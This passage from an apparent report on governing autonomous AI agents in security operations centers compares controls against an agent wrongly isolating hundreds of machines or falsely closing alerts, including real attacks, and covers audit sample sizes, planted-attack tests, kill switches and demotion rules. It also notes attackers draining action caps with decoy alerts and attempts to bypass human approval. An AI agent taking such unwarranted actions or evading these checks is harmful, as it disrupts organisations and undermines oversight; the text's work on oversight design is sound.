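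The A2C framework (automate, augment, collaborate) sets the level of human involvement separately for each alert. In the version described in *A2C* (Tariq, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2024), software compares each alert with its training data, handles familiar alerts automatically and passes unfamiliar ones to an analyst. If the analyst can't decide, they investigate the alert together with an AI. On a 1999 dataset of network intrusions, automation alone scored 33%, passing cases to an expert raised this to 35%, and joint investigation reached up to 96%. The experts were simulated, so the results depend heavily on what the researchers assumed an expert would know. Familiarity alone also can't determine how much freedom an agent should have, because a familiar alert can concern a hospital's medication server.

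Mohsin and colleagues report that an A2C prototype from a related paper missed fewer attacks. Nobody appears to have tested any of the three approaches in a working SOC.

### Five hundred isolations in a minute

Suppose a faulty update causes an agent to isolate 500 healthy machines (480 laptops and 20 servers) at a steady pace over one minute. The table shows what each control would do if used alone.

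| Control | Machines isolated | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute veto window before each isolation | About 470 if an analyst cancels one every ten seconds, or none if one click cancels all | Somebody has to be watching |
| Cap of ten isolations an hour | 10 | It also delays the response to a real outbreak |
| Update reaches 5% of machines first | About 25 | It doesn't help if false evidence affects every machine |
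| All servers on a protected list | 480 | Intruders can hide on protected servers |
| A person presses stop after 30 seconds | About 250 | The command has to get through |

The veto window works well only if the analyst can cancel the whole batch. If the window opens after the isolation, all 500 machines lose their connections and the veto only shortens the outage. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that any action an autonomous system finishes before a person can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. That seems too strong for a SOC with a careful standing authorization, because somebody approved the action in advance, but it is a fair criticism of a SOC that relies on the veto alone. There seem to be no studies of how often SOC analysts use a veto in time.

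A cap would stop the agent after little more than a second, even if nobody noticed the problem. The closest evidence from live operations comes from *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), which describes agents that repair faults in a large cloud provider's network. Software limits how often these agents act and how many devices they affect at once, and checks that enough spare equipment remains. Malik, who works for Microsoft, reports that fewer than 5% of repairs were unnecessary and that none of the unnecessary ones affected customers. But the agents were not responding to attackers, and the paper doesn't separate the effect of the caps from the effects of the other safeguards.

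If an agent is capped at ten actions, an attacker could use up the cap by setting off ten decoy alerts and then attack another machine. The system should therefore call someone who can raise the cap when the agent reaches it. A SOC could also cap mistakes instead of actions. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) tests agents with a limit on responses that lack clear evidence of an attack, but only in a simulator, and says each SOC would have to set its own limits.

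Staged rollout has to cover everything that changes the agent's behavior, including its model, its instructions and the detection data it receives. Some CrowdStrike customers had chosen to delay updates, but this didn't protect them in 2024 because the delay didn't cover detection data. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to notice a bad update. If the agent isolates machines only once or twice a week, a one-day trial on 5% of machines will probably reveal nothing. Past outages support staged rollout, but no controlled study shows how much it would help with AI agents.

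A list of protected machines goes out of date as new ones are installed. A new payments server, for example, has no protection until somebody adds it to the list. A rule based on the type of machine is easier to maintain. Microsoft currently limits Defender's automatic device isolation to workstations, but it publishes no comparison of how often Defender isolates devices wrongly with and without such a limit.

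A stop control has to prevent new actions and release the machines the agent has isolated. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency includes kill switches and rollback in its standard for government AI agents. The control also has to work when the agent has cut off the SOC's own console, so staff need a separate connection, an emergency account that can revoke the agent's access, and printed instructions. Isolated laptops that rely on a VPN may not receive the release order, but a timer on the laptop itself would end the isolation without it.

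The agent's permission can also expire. If it has to renew its credentials every five minutes, it will soon stop when it loses contact with the system that issues them. But an attacker who breaks that connection also disables the agent. A company has to decide whether that is worse than an agent that keeps running without contact, and it might reasonably decide differently for laptops and servers. The May guidance recommends short-lived credentials, though mainly to limit misuse. No published test seems to compare short-lived and long-lived credentials for this purpose in a SOC.

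Under the example policy, the agent could wrongly isolate at most ten laptops in the first hour, and no servers. An analyst would then have an hour to find the fault before the agent could isolate ten more.

### How many closed alerts to recheck

Caps do nothing about false closures. To find those, somebody has to reopen closed alerts and investigate them again.

Suppose an auditor picks closed alerts at random and finds no mistakes. If 1% of all closures were wrong, the chance that 299 random closures would all be correct is

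0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 4.95%.

An error-free sample of 299 therefore gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the closures are wrong. For any other rate p, the required sample is

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 0.1%, the sample is 2,995 alerts. At ten minutes per alert, the smaller audit takes about 50 hours and the larger one about 500, as long as checking a full day's 3,000 alerts by hand. Spread over 90 days, the larger audit would take five and a half hours a day.

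An auditor who finds one wrongly closed alert among 299 can claim only that the error rate is below about 1.6%. An audit has to start with 473 alerts to allow for one mistake and still show a rate below 1%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every wrong closure. In Microsoft's phishing trial, the catch rate was 54% with the agent's verdict on screen and 83% without it. At those rates, an auditor would need to review 554 alerts with the verdict shown and 360 with it hidden, so hiding it is an easy way to make an audit more efficient.

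Even a perfect score on an audit may reveal little about missed attacks. The agent described earlier, which closed 2,850 alerts, including all three real attacks, would pass the 299-alert audit 73% of the time. At the Illinois supercomputing center's rate of about 0.01% real attacks, an agent that closed every alert would pass the 299-alert audit 97% of the time and the larger one 74% of the time.

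Random audits are therefore good for finding an agent that makes frequent mistakes, but bad for finding one that misses rare attacks. The SOC can also check closures where a mistake is more likely or would do more harm. Closures that follow an empty search are an obvious choice, since one agent design wrongly dismissed nearly all attack alerts then. The calculation above works only for random samples, so it can't include the results of these targeted checks.

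### Planted attacks and shifts without the agent

Planted attacks can show what share of attacks the agent misses, which the random audit can't measure directly. A tester might log in to a dummy accountant's mailbox from an unfamiliar country and create a rule that forwards invoices. The SOC then checks whether the login raised an alert, whether the agent escalated it, and how long a person took to act. A test like this might have shown Target that warnings were reaching its SOC but nobody was following them up.

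By the same formula, if the agent escalates all of 59 planted attacks, the SOC can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of attacks like those. Running 59 tests takes far less work than rechecking 2,995 closures, but the result covers only the kinds of attack the testers thought of. Planting the same foreign login 59 times would count as little more than one test. The testers should also plant harmless activity that looks suspicious, such as an administrator resetting many passwords at once, to see whether the agent contains it by mistake.

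The SOC needs dummy accounts and spare machines for these tests, because the agent may disable or isolate them. It also has to record the tests where the agent can't read them, so that nobody later mistakes them for real attacks. That could easily have happened with the Illinois center's undocumented scanner. The May guidance recommends regular attack exercises against agents, including attempts to get around human approval. This is expert advice, and no published study seems to show that SOCs that follow it miss fewer attacks.

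The SOC can test its analysts by running drills without the agent. For example, it might switch the agent off for all alerts about email accounts during one shift a month, have analysts handle those alerts from start to finish, and compare the results with those from ordinary shifts. The drills also give analysts practice they may otherwise lose, and prepare them for times when the agent is unavailable or its underlying model refuses to help, as happened to Hugging Face. Switching the agent off for everything would leave analysts with 500 hours of work a day, so each drill has to be limited to a few kinds of alert. Nobody has established how often analysts need this practice.

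### When an agent should lose its autonomy

The people who bought an agent are less likely to explain away a bad mistake if they have written down beforehand what would make them withdraw its permission to act. The system that Malik describes withdraws permission automatically. If the agents fail too often on one type of fault, they lose autonomy for that type, and if failures rise everywhere, the whole system can return to giving advice only. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend reducing autonomy after failures, but neither source measures how much this helps.

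A simple rule might demote the agent after two false isolations in three months, but this rule becomes stricter as the agent isolates more machines. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has a 6% chance of breaking the rule if it isolates 40 machines in that period, and a 91% chance if it isolates 400. A maximum share of wrong actions is a better limit, along with a short list of mistakes that lead to immediate suspension, such as isolating a server or acting on a protected account. If the agent misses a planted attack, staff should at least review its permission to close alerts.

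Each of these rules depends on somebody recording the mistakes. If the help desk releases a wrongly isolated laptop and closes the ticket without telling the SOC, the mistake isn't counted against the agent. The help desk could record with one click whether each isolation was correct or a mistake when it releases the laptop.

The SOC also has to plan how to contain attacks after the agent loses a permission. If the agent can no longer isolate laptops, each isolation becomes a request to an analyst, who may already have 200 requests waiting. At night there may be no analyst on duty, and the attack would go uncontained. One solution is to let the agent keep a milder action, such as blocking a single connection, while people investigate what went wrong. Any analyst should be able to suspend a permission immediately, but only the person responsible for that permission should be able to restore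 it.

### Does this only move control to the policy writers?

Standing authorizations move decisions from the analyst who can see the case to someone who wrote a table weeks earlier, and who may be a manager who has never triaged an alert. That person could not have known, for example, that a laptop would belong to a surgeon in the middle of an operation. A mistake in the table also affects every case it covers, whereas different analysts tend to make different mistakes.

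This objection is serious because control does move from the analyst to the policy writer. But the analyst with 2.4 minutes per request has little control to lose. A policy writer can take a week, ask the finance department when payroll runs, and try the draft on last month's alerts to see which machines the agent would have isolated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions allow the policy writer to hold this control if the writer understands the agent.

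Yan's study is the only experiment close to this question. The group with standing rules blocked fewer unwanted actions, but the rules let through at most 15 of the 148 that went ahead, and people had approved the rest. The participants were not security staff, and they wrote their own rules without testing them.

Analysts can keep some control if they help write the policy and can suspend any part of it during a shift. They also need a way to report cases the policy handled badly. If analysts keep overriding the same rule, they have probably noticed something its author missed.

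### When the agent belongs to an outside provider

Many companies pay an outside firm to watch their networks, and that firm may bring its own agent. The provider knows more about attacks than the client does, but it may not know that the client's payroll runs at 6:00. Sometimes a third company stands between the client and the agent's developer. Blackpoint Cyber sells its agent to firms that run other companies' IT, so if the agent suspends an accountant's login by mistake, the accountant's employer may never have dealt with Blackpoint.

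The contract has to settle what a SOC would otherwise settle internally, including who may approve an action overnight and who pays if it was wrong. It should list actions by name. A clause that allows "reversible actions" would be ambiguous, because Microsoft counts isolating a machine as reversible and UnderDefense does not. The provider should also tell the client before switching to a new model, because the client approved the old one.

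If a provider caps its agent at isolating ten machines an hour at each of its 50 clients, a faulty update can isolate 500 machines in an hour without exceeding any client's cap. The provider needs a second cap across all its clients, and no client can check that cap from its own logs. Each client should also have its own way to shut the agent out, in case the provider's systems are down or an intruder has taken them over.

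Research on this problem is thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites work on military coalitions, where agents coordinate defenses across organizations but refer high-impact actions to people. It also cites Knack and Burke, who found that autonomous defense requires explicit limits on irreversible actions, a shared vocabulary, auditable logs and clear escalation rules. These are sensible terms for a contract between a security provider and its client, but neither study seems to have tested them in that setting. A client can run a small test by staging a harmless attack one night and seeing whom the provider calls.
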